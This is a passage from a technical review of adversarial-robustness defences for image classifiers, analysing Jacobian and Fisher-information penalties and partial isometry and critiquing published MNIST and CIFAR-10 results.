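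Layer-wise penalties have similar problems and give no certificate. Gu and Rigazio proposed a full Jacobian penalty against adversarial examples in 2014, but they thought it required too much computation and penalised each layer's Jacobian separately instead. Hoffman and colleagues report that later work found this lowered clean accuracy and added little robustness.

Penalising the Jacobian of an intermediate layer's output also works less well than the full penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes tried this on MNIST with each of the last two hidden layers. The average DeepFool distance was 20.67% without a penalty, 23.19% with the penalty on the second-to-last hidden layer, 28.16% with it on the last hidden layer, and 34.24% with the full Jacobian penalty. The layers after the penalised one can still amplify whatever variation is left. The intermediate penalty was also slower to compute, because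 the last hidden layer has 1,024 outputs and the network has only ten logits.

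## Fisher-information penalties and partial isometry

A Jacobian penalty on the logits does not account for the network's confidence, even though a logit change that would decide between two evenly matched classes hardly affects a near-certain prediction. Fisher information reflects this difference because it measures how fast the predicted probabilities change with the image. It contains the Jacobian, weighted by the probabilities, and this weighting causes most of the difficulties with Fisher-information defences.

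### The Fisher information matrix of a picture

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the predictions at x and x + δ it is

KL = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log(pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + δ))

This is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. For a small δ, we can expand each log pₖ(x + δ) to second order. The first-order term contains Σₖ pₖ∇log pₖ, which equals Σₖ ∇pₖ. It vanishes because the probabilities always add up to one. The second-order term leaves

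KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the picture, with 3,072 rows and columns on CIFAR-10. Apart from its sign, ∇log pₖ is the loss gradient the picture would have if its label were k. The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore the average squared l2 norm of the loss gradient over labels drawn from the network's prediction, whereas a loss-gradient penalty uses only the true label.

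With J as the Jacobian of the logits, F = JᵀBJ, where B = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For two classes this reduces to

F = p(1 − p) · hhᵀ

where h = J₁ − J₂ is the gradient of the gap between the two logits. The only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖h‖₂². For the three-pixel picture with the rows (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 1, −2), h is (4, −3, 3) and ‖h‖₂² is 34. If the correct logit leads by 1, the eigenvalue is 6.7. If it leads by 5, the eigenvalue is 0.23, although the Jacobian is the same.

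### The worst direction under l2

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used this approximation to build the one-step spectral attack (OSSA). Under an l2 budget of ε, δᵀFδ is largest when δ points along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the KL divergence is then about ½ε²λ. In the example with a lead of 1, a budget of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.033. The exact value is 0.036 if the perturbation shrinks the lead and 0.030 if it points the opposite way. The eigenvector doesn't determine the sign of δ, so OSSA has to choose it.

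1. Start from a random vector η of length 1.
2. For each class k, compute the loss gradient gₖ as if k were the label.
3. Replace η with Σₖ pₖ(gₖ · η)gₖ, which equals Fη, and scale it back to length 1.
4. Repeat step 3 until the direction settles. It is then the top eigenvector.
5. Scale η to the budget, and reverse it if it does not raise the loss for the correct label.

The attack does not need to store F. Zhao and colleagues sampled classes from the model's predicted distribution instead of summing over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which cut the computation time from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds.

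With ten classes, F has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because B cancels any change that is equal for all logits. At least 3,063 independent directions in a CIFAR-10 picture therefore leave the prediction unchanged to this order. This is another reason random noise cannot replace an attack in training. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) compares the effect of the worst perturbation, ½ε²λ, with that of Gaussian noise of the same size, which is ε²/2n times the trace of F for n pixel values. The trace is at most 9λ here, so noise changes a CIFAR-10 prediction by at most 9/3072, or about 0.3%, as much as the worst perturbation does.

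Terzi and colleagues conclude that l2 adversarial training amounts to penalising λ. They derive this for the features that feed the last layer, and the same expansion applies to the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, however, they measured the Fisher information of the weights, not of the input, and found that it fell as the perturbation budget used in training grew. For a logistic classifier with weights w, the trace of the input's Fisher information matrix is proportional to ‖w‖₂², which suggests that adversarial training should also shrink the weights. They found that it did so only for l2 budgets above 1.

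### Why there is no l-infinity version

The eigenvector is the worst direction only because the budget limits the l2 norm. One might hope to obtain an l-infinity version by measuring perturbations with a different matrix M, so that a perturbation v has length √(vᵀMv). Every length of this form obeys the parallelogram law:

‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖²

No matrix M gives the l-infinity norm in the form √(xᵀMx), because every norm of that form satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖², and the l-infinity norm does not. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the vectors u, v, u + v and u − v all have an l-infinity norm of 1, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Letting M vary between pictures doesn't remove the mismatch, since the law has to hold at each picture. The perturbations within a given budget form an ellipsoid under a matrix norm and a cube under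 the l-infinity norm.

The largest δᵀFδ inside the cube occurs at one of the corners, of which there are 2³⁰⁷² on CIFAR-10, and the top eigenvector does not generally point to it. For two classes, the dual norm gives the maximum as ε²p(1 − p)‖h‖₁². In the example, ‖h‖₁ is 10, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 triples the estimated KL divergence, from 0.033 to 0.098. A penalty on the eigenvalues of F limits ‖h‖₂, so it leaves the same gap under l-infinity as any other l2 penalty.

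### From the largest eigenvalue to a sum of inverse probabilities

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, aim to add μλ to the training loss, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F and μ sets the penalty's strength. F is too large to compute for large images, and λ has no explicit formula. They get round both problems in three steps.

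1. Write F = SᵀGS, where S is the Jacobian of the probabilities and G is the Fisher matrix of the prediction with respect to the probabilities themselves. With ten classes, G has ten rows and columns.
2. Replace the largest eigenvalue of F with the largest eigenvalue of G.
3. Replace that eigenvalue with the trace of G, which is at least as large because all the eigenvalues of G are positive.

The derivative of log pᵢ is 1/pᵢ with respect to pᵢ and zero with respect to the other probabilities. Squaring it and weighting it by pᵢ gives 1/pᵢ, so the final loss is

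L + μ Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

Step 2 discards S, the only factor that describes how the outputs respond to the pixels. The penalty then depends only on the probabilities at the clean picture. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training pictures get the same penalty, even if one network's probabilities change far more sharply near those pictures.

The step causes a problem because S shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For two classes, the rows of S are p(1 − p)h and −p(1 − p)h, and combining them with G gives the factor p(1 − p) in F. If p moves from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, while the penalty rises from 4 to 101. The penalty is the reciprocal of the factor, because 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). With h fixed, lowering the penalty therefore raises the Fisher information.

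Shen and colleagues' penalty softens the outputs, much as label smoothing does, though they consider label smoothing less well founded. With ten classes and μ = 0.024, the strength in their main comparison, the loss on an image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.285 and each wrong class about 0.079. Label smoothing with α = 0.79 has the same optimum.

### The MNIST distances

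The comparison uses a small convolutional network on MNIST and attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Clean accuracy stayed near 98.9% across the penalty strengths tested. The table gives the published mean distances. FGM is the l2 version of FGSM, and BIM, the basic iterative method, resembles PGD without a random start.

| Attack | Norm | Ordinary | With penalty | Ratio |
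|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | l-infinity | 0.107 | 0.170 | 1.6 |
| BIM | l-infinity | 0.0726 | 0.1070 | 1.5 |
| PGD, random start | l-infinity | 0.0730 | 0.1100 | 1.5 |
| FGM | l2 | 0.00584 | 0.00791 | 1.4 |
| BIM | l2 | 0.00158 | 0.00273 | 1.7 |
| DeepFool | l2 | 0.00215 | 0.00267 | 1.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | l2 | 0.00145 | 0.00204 | 1.4 |
| BIM | l1 | 0.0210 | 0.0273 | 1.3 |
| JSMA | l0 (pixels changed) | 28.3 | 48.2 | 1.7 |

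The l2 figures make sense as mean squared changes per pixel. They cannot be ordinary l2 norms with pixels from 0 to 1, because Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 1.76 to reach a random class on MNIST, over a thousand times as much. If the figures are mean squared changes, the Carlini–Wagner distance is about √(784 × 0.00145) = 1.07 for the ordinary network and 1.26 for the penalised one, a gain of about 19% rather than 41%.

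On the same reading, BIM needs about 1.11 on the ordinary network and 1.46 on the penalised one. It nearly matches Carlini–Wagner on the first network but is much weaker on the second, so it overstates the gain. All three l-infinity attacks in the table follow the gradient of the loss, as BIM does, and may overstate the gain in the same way. Even if the reported distances are accurate, the l-infinity distance of 0.107 is about a third of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and the l2 distance of 1.26 is below the usual 2.0.

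The defence did best against OSSA, which fooled the network on fewer than 10% of the pictures with μ = 0.022 and an l2 perturbation of 6. With μ = 0.02, three other one-step attacks of that size fooled it on more than 60%, which Shen and colleagues find reasonable because they designed the defence with OSSA in mind. Since Carlini–Wagner succeeds with much smaller perturbations, the OSSA result reflects the weakness of a single step. The evidence from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs is limited for the same reason, because they tested only OSSA there.

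They also tested the penalised network on adversarial examples made against the ordinary network, and it classified at least 92% of them correctly. Most of these attacks stop at the smallest perturbation that works, so the images lie just across the ordinary network's decision boundary and are unlikely to fool another network.

### A Fisher penalty that keeps the Jacobian

The robust information bottleneck of Pensia and colleagues keeps the dependence on the pixels. It looks for a random feature T of the picture X that predicts the label Y well but whose distribution changes little as X changes. One version minimises

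−I(T; Y) + βΦ(T|X)

Here I(T; Y) is the mutual information, or how much information T contains about the label, Φ(T|X) is the trace of the Fisher matrix averaged over pictures, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The older information bottleneck instead penalises I(T; X), the mutual information between T and the picture. Stretching or shrinking the pixel scale in some direction changes Φ but not I(T; X), so I(T; X) doesn't measure how far an attacker has to move. A limit on Φ also limits I(T; X), so a feature that is robust in this sense is also compressed.

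Two special cases connect this method to the other penalties. If T is a linear function AX plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, Φ equals ‖A‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. If T is a binary output with a logistic probability, Pensia and colleagues observe that the penalty encourages confident predictions as well as small weights, whereas penalising the sum of inverse probabilities discourages confident predictions.

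A network can satisfy the exact penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying the weights and constant of classifier A by 20 lowers its Fisher information from 0.23 to 0.0025 without moving the boundary. The Gaussian version prevents this because scaling up A makes it larger relative to the fixed noise, which raises Φ. Pensia and colleagues report that their method increases robustness on synthetic and real data.

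### Partial isometry

Shi-Garrier and colleagues do not push Fisher information towards zero. They compute how sensitive the network may be, given how far its prediction is from a different label, and train it to have that sensitivity. They measure distances between predictions with the Fisher–Rao distance, which comes from adding up small Fisher-information steps along the shortest path. Taking the square root of each probability and doubling it places every distribution on a sphere of radius 2, where the distance is the length of an arc:

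d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

They chose this distance because of Chentsov's theorem. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric on distributions (one that measures small steps with an inner product) that is unaffected by statistically irrelevant detail. For example, splitting a class into two by tossing a coin leaves every Fisher–Rao distance unchanged. The theorem is a good reason to compare whole distributions this way, but an attacker only needs to change which class has the highest probability.

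Let r be the distance from the prediction to the nearest distribution with a different top class. If no perturbation within the l2 budget ε moves the prediction by r or more, the label cannot change. Checking this directly would require examining the prediction for every perturbation within the budget, so Shi-Garrier and colleagues make three assumptions.

Assumption 1 replaces the distances with rates of change at the clean picture. Nine probabilities determine the tenth, so the Jacobian of the probabilities needs only nine rows. Multiplying it by a square root of their Fisher matrix, which has a closed form, gives a matrix M with F = MᵀM. The condition is then that no singular value of M exceeds r/ε.

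Assumption 2 is that M has full rank, which means that the prediction responds in nine independent directions and ignores the rest.

Assumption 3 requires all nine singular values to equal r/ε, rather than only limiting them from above. The network is then a partial isometry, which here means that it multiplies distances by r/ε in the directions to which its output responds. The justification is experimental, since this stricter condition made networks more robust than the upper limit did.

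The equation is equivalent to MMᵀ = (r/ε)²I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty measures the departure from it:

(1/81) · ‖MMᵀ − (r/ε)²I‖_F

Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty pulls singular values up as well as down. With a target of 0.45, the square of a singular value of 0.1 differs from the target's square by 0.19, while the square of 0.6 differs by 0.16. The smaller value is therefore penalized more, although only the larger one breaks the original condition. Pulling small values up stops the output from becoming insensitive to the image. Shi-Garrier and colleagues argue that suppressing the eigenvalues without a target may reduce accuracy more than robustness requires. They also note the resemblance to Parseval networks.

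### Testing the target

Assumption 1 fails for confident predictions. With two classes, logits that are linear in the pixels, p = 0.99 and the MNIST budget of 5.6, the distance r is 1.37. The condition is then √(p(1 − p)) · ‖h‖₂ = 1.37/5.6, so ‖h‖₂ = 2.46. The logit gap is ln 99, or 4.6, so the attacker reaches the boundary at an l2 distance of 4.6/2.46 = 1.9, about a third of the intended 5.6. The Fisher information is small at the clean image only because the network is confident there, and it grows as the attack approaches the boundary. Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge that the local condition gives no guarantee at arbitrary distances.

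Approximating r adds another error. Training replaces r with the distance to the uniform distribution, which is 2 arccos(Σᵢ √pᵢ / √10) for ten classes. The uniform distribution lies on the boundary of every class, so this distance is at least r, the distance to the nearest class boundary. The condition limits the singular values to r/ε, so overestimating r allows a more sensitive network. A safe replacement would have to be a lower bound on r.

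| Prediction among ten classes | Distance used in training | True distance r |
|---|---|---|
| One class certain | 2.50 | 1.57 |
| One class at 0.9, the others equal | 1.85 | 1.28 |
| Two classes at 0.5 each | 2.21 | 0 |

When the network is certain of its prediction, the nearest distribution with a different label is an even split between two classes, not the uniform distribution, so the target is 1.59 times too large. Even if F stayed constant around the picture, the condition would guarantee robustness only up to 5.6/1.59 = 3.5. The error is worst for a picture on the border between two classes, where no sensitivity is safe but the target is still almost as high as when the network is certain.

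An exact formula follows from the same sphere. With p₁ and p₂ as the two largest probabilities,

r = 2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂) / √2)

This is as easy to compute as the bound, so it could be used in training. The published condition does not guarantee robustness, so partial isometry is best seen as a heuristic, though it outscored the other low-compute defences in its developers' tests.

### Fisher information as a measure of robustness

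*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest eigenvalue of F to compare trained networks rather than to train them. It averages the eigenvalue over test images, and a lower average should mean a more robust network. It also reports the average of the eigenvalue's reciprocal, for which higher is better.

Theorem 3 in Zhang and colleagues' main text bounds the eigenvalue by the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared spectral norm of the logit Jacobian, which is too small by a factor of two. For p = (0.5, 0.5), the matrix B has the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and its largest eigenvalue is 0.5, while the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) is 0.25. The three-pixel picture is a counterexample to the theorem. With a lead of 1, the printed bound is 0.197 × 17 = 3.3, but the true eigenvalue is 6.7. The proof in their appendix includes the missing factor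 of 2. The error does not affect the measured values, which they compute directly from F.

They used 500 pictures for each comparison. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four networks trained on Carlini–Wagner examples, with the share of correctly classified pictures that each attack fooled. PGD had an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and both attacks used 20 steps.

| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success (%) | PGD success (%) |
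|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3 | 56.0 |

Ranking the networks by the average reciprocal gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Ranking them by the average eigenvalue gives the same order except that ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 are swapped. ViT-B-16 is the easiest to fool with PGD, although its average eigenvalue is the second lowest. Four networks are too few to establish a correlation. Zhang and colleagues also derive a ranking from bounds on each architecture. It places VGG16 second from the bottom, but VGG16 is the most robust network in every column. They present the metric as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks.

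Adversarial training lowered the input Fisher information in one of their comparisons. A ResNet18 trained on Carlini–Wagner examples had an average eigenvalue of 0.82, compared with 2.38 after ordinary training. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 93.6% to 29.6%, but PGD under l-infinity still succeeded on 86.7% of the images. Zhang and colleagues attribute PGD's success to training and testing with different attacks. The change of norm is another likely reason, since the eigenvalue describes only l2 perturbations.

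The metric also increases with confidence. Zhang and colleagues take a small Fisher information at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable region, but the rescaled classifier A is a counterexample. Under their approximation, the eigenvalue for a confident network is proportional to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the gap between the two largest logits, so its reciprocal grows exponentially with m. This probably explains the value of 97,686 for VGG16, which a few images classified very confidently could produce on their own.

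Computing the metric took about three times as long as running 20-step PGD on a ResNet18. The white-box method works with a matrix that has one row per class and the same nonzero eigenvalues as F, and is small enough to solve exactly for ten classes. A black-box version estimates the response to random directions in pixel space from the output probabilities alone. Random directions almost never align with the top eigenvector, and the estimates were far too low, at 0.0056 instead of 5.95 on a set of medical images and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100. Both versions ranked the two datasets in the same order, which is the only agreement between them that Zhang and colleagues report.

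## Distillation, Jacobian, Fisher and isometry defences in one experiment

Shi-Garrier and colleagues tested partial isometry alongside defensive distillation, the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, and the penalty on inverse probabilities that Shen and colleagues derived from Fisher information. They also included an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. This is one of the few experiments that compare these defences on the same architecture and against the same attacks. On MNIST, isometry did better than distillation and the two penalties, as the group had trained them. The results don't support the group's other claims that isometry is better suited to l2 attacks, beats adversarial training at large perturbation budgets and doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

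### MNIST under AutoAttack

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 channels, and one hidden layer of 128 units. Training ran for 30 epochs in batches of 64 images, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Partial isometry used an l2 budget of 5.6 and a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶. The weight is so small because the group did not normalise the penalty. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps with an l-infinity budget of 0.2.

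The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The "change" columns give the difference from the undefended network in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | l2, 1.5 | Change | l-infinity, 0.15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.01 | 35.70 | – | 10.38 | – |
| Partial isometry | 96.51 | 43.38 | +7.7 | 22.15 | +11.8 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95 | 38.74 | +3.0 | 13.30 | +2.9 |
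| Distillation | 98.81 | 35.35 | −0.4 | 9.63 | −0.8 |
| Fisher penalty | 98.84 | 1.68 | −34.0 | 0.03 | −10.4 |
| PGD adversarial training | 98.98 | 73.34 | +37.6 | 95.43 | +85.1 |

Distillation has no benefit here, which fits Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that it adds almost nothing on MNIST.

The Fisher penalty made the network far easier to attack than no defence. Shen and colleagues had reported the opposite on MNIST, where their penalty increased the distance to adversarial examples under every attack they tried. The penalty may have done harm because it limits the correct logit's lead on the clean image but not how fast that lead changes with the pixels. If the lead shrinks while the logits stay equally steep, the decision boundary moves closer. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Shen and colleagues also found a gain under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits.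 The two experiments may also have used different penalty strengths. Shi-Garrier and colleagues don't report theirs, so their poor result applies to the network they trained and not necessarily to other strengths.

### The swapped budgets

The published article swaps the budgets, giving 0.15 for l2 and 1.5 for l-infinity. Shi-Garrier's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine* (2024), covers the same experiment and reports identical accuracies with the budgets in the table above. The thesis must be right, because the article's budgets are incompatible with the accuracies.

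With pixels from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 1.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, and a network would have to give them all the same label. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the test set, so no network could score higher than that against a competent attack, but the adversarially trained network scored 95.43%. The article's l2 budget of 0.15 is implausibly small, because it would not reduce an undefended network's accuracy from 99% to 36%. It is less than 2% of the norm of a typical digit and about a twelfth of the average distance that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random wrong class.

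Comparing these figures with other MNIST results requires the corrected budgets. These are smaller than the usual ones, at 1.5 instead of 2.0 under l2 and 0.15 instead of 0.3 under l-infinity, so every network in the table would probably score lower in a standard test.

### Whether isometry favours l2

The undefended, distilled, Jacobian and isometry networks are all more robust under l2 than under l-infinity, because the l-infinity attack is stronger at these budgets. A change of 0.15 to every pixel has an l2 norm of 4.2, nearly three times the l2 budget. Shi-Garrier and colleagues attribute the difference in the Jacobian and isometry networks to their design for l2, but the undefended network also has higher accuracy under l2 (35.70%) than under l-infinity (10.38%).

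The experiment cannot determine which norm isometry suits better, because it tests only one budget in each. Compared with the undefended network, isometry gains more under l-infinity than under l2, but the two gains start from different baselines. The Jacobian penalty gains about the same under both. Isometry closes about 20% of the gap to the adversarially trained network under l2 and about 14% under l-infinity, but the l-infinity gap is so wide partly because adversarial training used l-infinity attacks. Some gain in both norms is unsurprising, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found l1 and l2 gradient penalties interchangeable in small networks.

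The isometry network also falls far short of its target, which was robustness to l2 changes of up to 5.6, and therefore to l-infinity changes of up to 0.2. AutoAttack fooled the network on more than half of the test images with an l2 budget of 1.5, about a quarter of the target, and on nearly three quarters with an l-infinity budget of 0.15. Even a network that met the isometry condition exactly would have no guarantee of robustness at these distances, and this one may not have met it closely, because training only penalises violations of it.

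### How secure the MNIST ranking is

Isometry leads the Jacobian penalty by 4.6 points under l2 and 8.9 points under l-infinity, but it loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, while the Jacobian penalty loses almost none. A stronger Jacobian penalty might have narrowed the gap. When Jakubovitz and Giryes let clean accuracy on MNIST fall by 0.6 points, their Jacobian penalty increased the average DeepFool distance by about two thirds. Part of isometry's lead could come from tuning, because Shi-Garrier and colleagues report the isometry penalty's weight, which they chose for the best trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but not the weights of the other two penalties or the distillation temperature.

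The table also lacks a measure of variation between runs. In a separate test, the group's isometry network correctly classified 94.03% of the 10,000 clean test pictures, 2.5 points below the ten-run average. This difference is about ten times the sampling error for a test set of that size, so either the runs vary considerably or the two tests used different settings. If robust accuracy had a standard deviation of five points between runs, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The Jacobian penalty's three-point gain could then be chance, but isometry's l-infinity gain of 11.8 points would still be clear.

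Adversarial training is far ahead in both norms, although it used only l-infinity attacks. It more than doubles accuracy under l2 in Shi-Garrier and colleagues' table, although they say that it protects only against the chosen attack at the chosen budget. Its l2 figure may be too high, because the network could have learned to ignore small pixel changes. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, that shortcut kept PGD from finding l2 adversarial examples, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks also rely on gradients. The 30-point lead over isometry under l2 is therefore less certain than the 73-point lead under l-infinity.

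### The claim about large perturbations

According to the abstract, the isometry defence is more robust than adversarial training against large perturbations. This claim rests on a separate MNIST test with l-infinity PGD (40 steps of size 0.01). Each network was tested only on images it classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 0.2 for the undefended network, 0.325 for the adversarially trained one and 0.4 for the isometry network.

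The attack's forty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.4 in total. If the attack starts at the clean picture, a pixel changes by the full 0.4 only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and raising the budget above 0.4 has no effect. In that case, accuracy that stays high at larger budgets is not evidence of robustness. But the limit applies to all three networks, so it does not by itself explain why isometry scored higher than adversarial training.

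AutoAttack gives stronger evidence against the claim. Every perturbation within a budget of 0.15 is also within a budget of 0.4, so true robust accuracy at 0.4 cannot exceed that at 0.15. AutoAttack left the isometry networks with 22.15% at 0.15. PGD left 50% at 0.4, or 47% if misclassified clean pictures count as errors, so it missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the test set. The undefended network shows the same problem, with 50% under PGD at 0.2 and 10.38% under AutoAttack at 0.15. That network has no defence that could mask its gradients, so the PGD attack itself was probably weak. (These comparisons assume that the networks in the two tests were similar.)

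A difference in pixel scale could explain part of this pattern. If the PGD test applied its budgets after dividing the pixels by their standard deviation (about 0.31 on MNIST), a budget of 0.2 would be about 0.06 on the original scale. This would make the PGD and AutoAttack results consistent for the undefended and isometry networks, but not for the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under PGD would then fall to 50% at a budget of about 0.10, although AutoAttack left it at 95.43% with a larger budget of 0.15.

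The group did not run AutoAttack at 0.4, so we don't know which of the two defended networks is more robust at that budget. The adversarially trained network might also do very badly there, since it was trained at only 0.2. But adversarial training can use larger budgets when they are needed, as Maini and colleagues did successfully at 0.3.

### CIFAR-10 with transferred examples

For CIFAR-10, the group used each defence to fine-tune DenseNet121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial training used FGSM this time. Neither the article nor the thesis gives a training budget for isometry or FGSM on this dataset. The attack was gray-box l-infinity PGD, with a separate undefended DenseNet121 as the substitute. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

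| Training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.93 | 2.49 | 0.47 |
| Partial isometry | 76.86 | 40.17 | 39.68 |
| Jacobian penalty | 86.17 | 8.56 | 3.66 |
| Distillation | 84.96 | 7.54 | 3.35 |
| Fisher penalty | 89.98 | 9.74 | 4.05 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 80.78 | 68.82 | 66.61 |

Accuracy on transferred examples is only an upper bound on white-box accuracy. The bound is low enough to be conclusive for the distilled, Jacobian-penalised and Fisher-penalised networks, which keep at most about 4% accuracy at 8/255 even against an attacker who does not know their weights. Tuning may again be part of the reason. Distillation lowered clean accuracy by eight points here, while Papernot and colleagues had reported changes of less than 1.4 points.

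The bound of 39.68% leaves almost all the important questions about the isometry defence unanswered. Transferred examples at 4/255 fool the network on nearly half of the pictures it classified correctly, but doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only another half a point. White-box accuracy normally falls much further when the budget doubles. On ImageNet, doubling the AutoAttack budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient-penalised network by nearly 15 points.

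This attack never used the isometry network's gradient, so the plateau doesn't prove that isometry masks gradients. PGD used the extra budget to raise the substitute network's loss, and those changes may not affect a network that relies on different features. Isometry lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, so it probably changed the network more than the other penalties did. The table may therefore partly measure how much each network still resembles the substitute. The undefended network clearly resembles it closely, since the transferred examples fool it almost every time. This may be because both networks started from the same ImageNet weights.

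A gray-box attack would be stronger with a better-chosen substitute, as Mądry and colleagues found when they used an independently trained copy of their defended network. An attacker who knew or guessed the defence could likewise train a substitute with the isometry penalty.

The result for adversarial training is no more reliable. Its 66.61% accuracy at 8/255 is about what the best RobustBench entry of 2021 kept under AutoAttack, which is not a credible white-box score for a network fine-tuned with FGSM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested wide residual networks trained with FGSM at the same budget as the attack. Over three runs, their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 61.58% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The networks trained at 8/255 still had 84.89% clean accuracy, so the collapse was not visible on clean images. The DenseNet121 in this experiment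 might have collapsed too, and the transferred examples would not have revealed it.

The CIFAR-10 table therefore does not show whether isometry or adversarial training is the better defence, but it does suggest that isometry offers some protection against an attacker who has only an ordinary substitute network. With isometry, the share of misclassified clean pictures rose from 7% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.0% to 3.5% on MNIST, although Shi-Garrier and colleagues conclude that their method increases robustness without harming accuracy.

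### Later work

No later work seems to compare all four defences under strong attacks in both norms. Zhang and colleagues cite the Fisher penalty and partial isometry as earlier work, but they study how to measure robustness. Wu and Li tested Jacobian penalties for both norms, but attacked each network only in the norm that matched its penalty.

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compare the loss-gradient penalty with a new penalty on the gradient of log Σₖ exp(zₖ). This gradient equals Σₖ pₖJₖ, the average of the logit Jacobian's rows weighted by the predicted probabilities. They argue that the loss-gradient penalty restricts the network's reliance on fragile features only for the labelled class, whereas theirs does so for all classes.

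The new penalty covers the weighted average of the Jacobian's rows. The Fisher matrix excludes this average and measures only how far the rows differ from it. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5 and their rows are opposite, the average is zero, although a small perturbation can change the label. When a prediction is confident, the average is close to the predicted class's row, so the penalty limits how fast that class's logit can change. Comparing this penalty with Fisher penalties would be informative, but would still leave out distillation.

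### An experiment that would settle the ranking

To separate the effect of each defence from the effect of its tuning, an experimenter would have to train each one at several strengths and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If isometry still gave higher robust accuracy than the Jacobian penalty when both networks had 96.5% clean accuracy on MNIST, tuning could no longer explain the difference. Each setting would need at least five runs, with the spread reported. The experiment should also include networks with smooth activation functions. DenseNet121 normally uses ReLU, which greatly weakened the loss-gradient penalty in tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Training with the isometry or Jacobian penalty also involves differentiating the network twice, so ReLU may weaken them too.

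The main test would be white-box AutoAttack at several budgets in each norm, on both datasets. To test whether a penalty favours l2, the experimenter could pair l2 and l-infinity budgets that leave the undefended network with the same accuracy, so that gains in both norms start from the same baseline. On MNIST, that network kept 35.70% accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.5, so the matching l-infinity budget would be the one that also leaves 35.70%, somewhere below 0.15. The comparison should also include networks trained with PGD in each norm, because an l-infinity-trained network alone does not show how much l2 robustness is achievable.

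The experiment would need other attacks alongside AutoAttack. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack would be used to check the adversarially trained network's l2 score. For the Fisher-based defences, *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2024) provides a suitable adaptive attack. The attack measures distances between pictures by the Fisher information of the network's predictions and takes two straight steps that approximate a shortest path under this measure. It targets partial isometry's weakest assumption because it accounts for how Fisher information changes away from the clean picture, while partial isometry controls Fisher information only at that picture.

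Two of the checks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran on their gradient penalty would also help here. One is whether accuracy levels off as PGD takes more steps, and the other is whether it falls smoothly to zero as the attack budget grows. The isometry network on CIFAR-10 has not passed either check, and the second is especially important because the network's accuracy plateaus between 4/255 and 8/255.

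A much smaller test, running white-box AutoAttack at 8/255 on the existing CIFAR-10 isometry network, would resolve the largest uncertainty without any new training. If accuracy stayed near 39%, isometry would be about level with the curvature penalty CURE, which kept 38.5% under the same attack on a different architecture. If accuracy fell to 10%, isometry would be no better than the strongest Jacobian penalty that Gomes tested.

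## What the defences cost beside single-step adversarial training

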